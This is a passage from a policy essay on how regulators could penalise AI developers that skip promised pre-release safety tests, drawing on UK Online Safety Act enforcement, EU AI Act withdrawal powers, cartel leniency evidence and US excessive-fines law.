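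Britain's senior-manager offence covers only how a company responds to Ofcom's demands for information. Ofcom can send a company an information notice, which is legally binding, and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, that manager commits an offence if the company ignores the notice, lies in its answer or destroys the evidence, and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The offence wouldn't cover a vice-president who skipped a safety test, or a false claim on the company's website.

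Section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* adds more obstacles to prosecution. If a company fails to answer an information notice, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice, then a final decision, and wait for a deadline to pass before anyone can prosecute. Once Ofcom has fined the company for the failure, nobody can prosecute a manager for failing to prevent it. Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that Ofcom fined a file-sharing service £20,000 in December 2025 for not complying with an information notice. That small fine would have ruled out a case against any manager named in connection with the same failure.

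The offence appears to be unused so far, although by February 26, 2026, Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses alone. Lloyd (2026), in *Online Safety Act 2023*, answered for the government a parliamentary question from that month about how many companies the authorities had prosecuted under the act. The answer gave the number of fines but no figure for prosecutions.

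British ministers have since tried to link personal liability to harm. Moore reports in *Tech bosses could be held criminally liable* that in April 2026 the government proposed prison, a fine or both for senior executives whose companies disobey Ofcom's decisions on removing intimate images shared without consent, unless they have a reasonable excuse. A similar AI offence could apply to an executive who released a model after a regulator had ordered the company to test it first. The order would make the duty clear, and the state could prove that the executive knew about it.

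### Stopping the release

An order that keeps a model off the market takes away the earlier sales Dunmore wanted. The cost of the order also rises with the company's sales. Suppose a court withdraws the model for the five weeks the test takes, and each developer loses 10% of its revenue in that time. Dunmore would lose about $670 million and Pell less than $6 million. Each loss is roughly three times the fine needed to deter that company.

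*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the EU its power to restrict or withdraw a model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme measure available. Before the measure is requested, the AI Office can hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. For example, Dunmore might promise not to sell to new customers until the laboratory had finished.

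In 2018 the US Federal Reserve imposed such a limit on Wells Fargo, barring it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after scandals that included opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. The bank had paid $185 million in penalties over those accounts in 2016. The limit lasted until June 2025, when the Federal Reserve decided that the bank had fixed its controls well enough. The limit gave the bank a reason to improve, but seven years would be a long time to wait for an AI developer to do so.

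The force of this power depends heavily on when it can be used. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's income from Britain or block the service there. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can do this only while the service is still breaking its duties, and that an unpaid fine isn't enough. Under a rule like that, Dunmore could hide the skipped test for 90 days, run it when the state found out, and avoid the order. Griffiths suggested removing the requirement of a continuing breach and letting Ofcom demand interim action in urgent cases, because the court process is not especially quick.

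Withdrawing a model can hurt users who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that has built its software around the model. A court could limit this harm by blocking only new customers, or by barring Dunmore from training a larger model until it has tested the current one. No order can recall a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone may have a copy, so for those models the power to order withdrawal is useful only before release.

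### Caution and smaller developers

Developers could reasonably fear that penalties this large would make them too cautious. The Online Safety Act offers some support for this fear. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists complaints that the Act leads platforms to remove too much of what users post and discourages small, low-risk forums. An AI developer might similarly delay a useful medical model for months because its lawyers couldn't tell how much testing was enough.

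The risk is greatest when the duty is vague. Smith argues that companies must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. Dunmore knew exactly what it had promised, and the cautious choice was to spend about two weeks running the test. A legislature could therefore keep the largest penalties for companies that deliberately break a promise a court can check, or lie about keeping it, and use smaller ones where the wording is open to honest disagreement.

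Smaller developers are safest when the penalty is a percentage of revenue with no large fixed sum as an alternative. Britain's alternative maximum of £18 million would be 60% of revenue for a company that earns £30 million a year, although Ofcom doesn't have to impose the maximum. The American state laws spare the smallest developers, but Pell is just above their $500 million threshold, so a flat daily rate would be much more dangerous for it than a percentage of revenue.

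### Paying less for a prompt confession

A larger fine gives a company more reason to hide what it did, and a daily fine can make this worse. If Dunmore owes $1 million for each day since the release, confessing on day 60 costs $60 million, and the company may prefer to keep quiet and hope no one finds out.

The state can respond with the discount that Polinsky and Shavell suggest, which sets the fine for a developer that confesses just below what it would pay on average by keeping quiet. With a full fine of $215 million, the reduced fine is a little under $54 million, a discount of about 75%. The reduced fine is about what Dunmore gained from the early release, so a developer that confesses gives up its profit, while one that keeps quiet risks paying four times as much. If the chance of a fine were only 10%, the full fine would have to rise to about $540 million and the discount to 90%.

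Cartel cases suggest that companies respond to offers of leniency if they can rely on them. The US Justice Department's first leniency policy, from 1978, let officials decide whether to grant it, and about one company a year applied. In 1993 the department guaranteed leniency, and applications rose to about one a month. Nathan Miller's evidence indicates that the 1993 policy probably also deterred new cartels.

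The European evidence that leniency deters cartels is weaker. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that the EU's first leniency programme, which began in 1996, gave investigators more information and shortened cases by about a year and a half, but he found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. This difference may be partly because the early European rules left companies less certain of their discount than the American rules did.

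Dunmore has no partner that might confess first, but the engineer who was supposed to send the model to the laboratory could report the company first. If the law protects her when she reports, and the discount ends once the state has heard from somebody else, Dunmore has to confess quickly to get it.

Environmental law shows that discounts can work for a company acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and it excludes companies that keep repeating the violation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, so a discount works better alongside inspections than as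 a replacement for them.

The 21-day limit would suit AI safety well, because a confession on day 2 might let the state stop people from using an untested model, while one on day 89 mostly saves the Attorney General some work. The discount should shrink over time, and a company that planned to skip the test and then confess shouldn't get the discount at all.

### When is a fine unconstitutional?

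The Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment limits what American governments can take as punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash that he could lawfully take abroad. The Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of it, because the amount was grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offence. The Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the clause also binds the states, but it has never decided whether the clause protects companies.

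California's courts have applied this limit to companies. In a 2005 case about free cigarettes, the state's Supreme Court listed four considerations: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay.

Dunmore could argue that $2.1 billion is absurd for failing to run a test when nobody was hurt, especially when neighbouring laws cap penalties at $1 million or $3 million. The state would point to the deliberate lie, the scale of the danger and Dunmore's wealth. A fine of $215 million would be much easier to defend, because the state could show how the amount follows from what the company gained and how hard it was to catch. Taking back only the gain would be even easier to defend. An order to withhold a model until the company has tested it isn't a fine, so the clause shouldn't limit it.

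### Will regulators use the powers they have?

A high maximum fine achieves little if the regulator never imposes fines close to it. According to Griffiths, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by October 6, 2026, totalling just over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that the largest fine in Ofcom's campaign on age checks was £1.35 million as of March.

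Ofcom has so far mostly fined small services based overseas, for which 10% of revenue may not be much, so those fines don't show what Ofcom would do to a large company. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay their fines more often, partly because they tend to have assets in Britain that the regulator can pursue. Smith reports that critics still call Ofcom too risk-averse. In September, Ofcom argued in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* that formal investigations take time and that other approaches can often prevent harm sooner.

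Some evidence supports Ofcom. Its chief executive told MPs in October that of nine services with unpaid fines, two had introduced effective age checks and four had blocked British users, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* (2026). So six of the nine had removed the danger to British children without paying. The investigation or the threat of being blocked may have mattered more than the fine. Dunmore is much less likely to leave a large market over a fine, so a regulator would have to make it comply.

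Regulators have understandable reasons to avoid very large sanctions. The company will appeal, the case may take up staff for years, and a defeat could weaken the law for everyone else. Published guidelines help a little. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* reports that Ofcom's guidelines cover factors such as the company's gain, its past violations, its cooperation and whether senior management knew. But an official can consider all of these and still choose a small penalty.

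A legislature could instead set a starting amount and require the court or regulator to give reasons for going below it. If the starting amount for deliberately skipping a test were 0.3% of turnover, it would be about $210 million for Dunmore and $1.8 million for Pell. Both figures are close to the penalties needed in the 90-day example.
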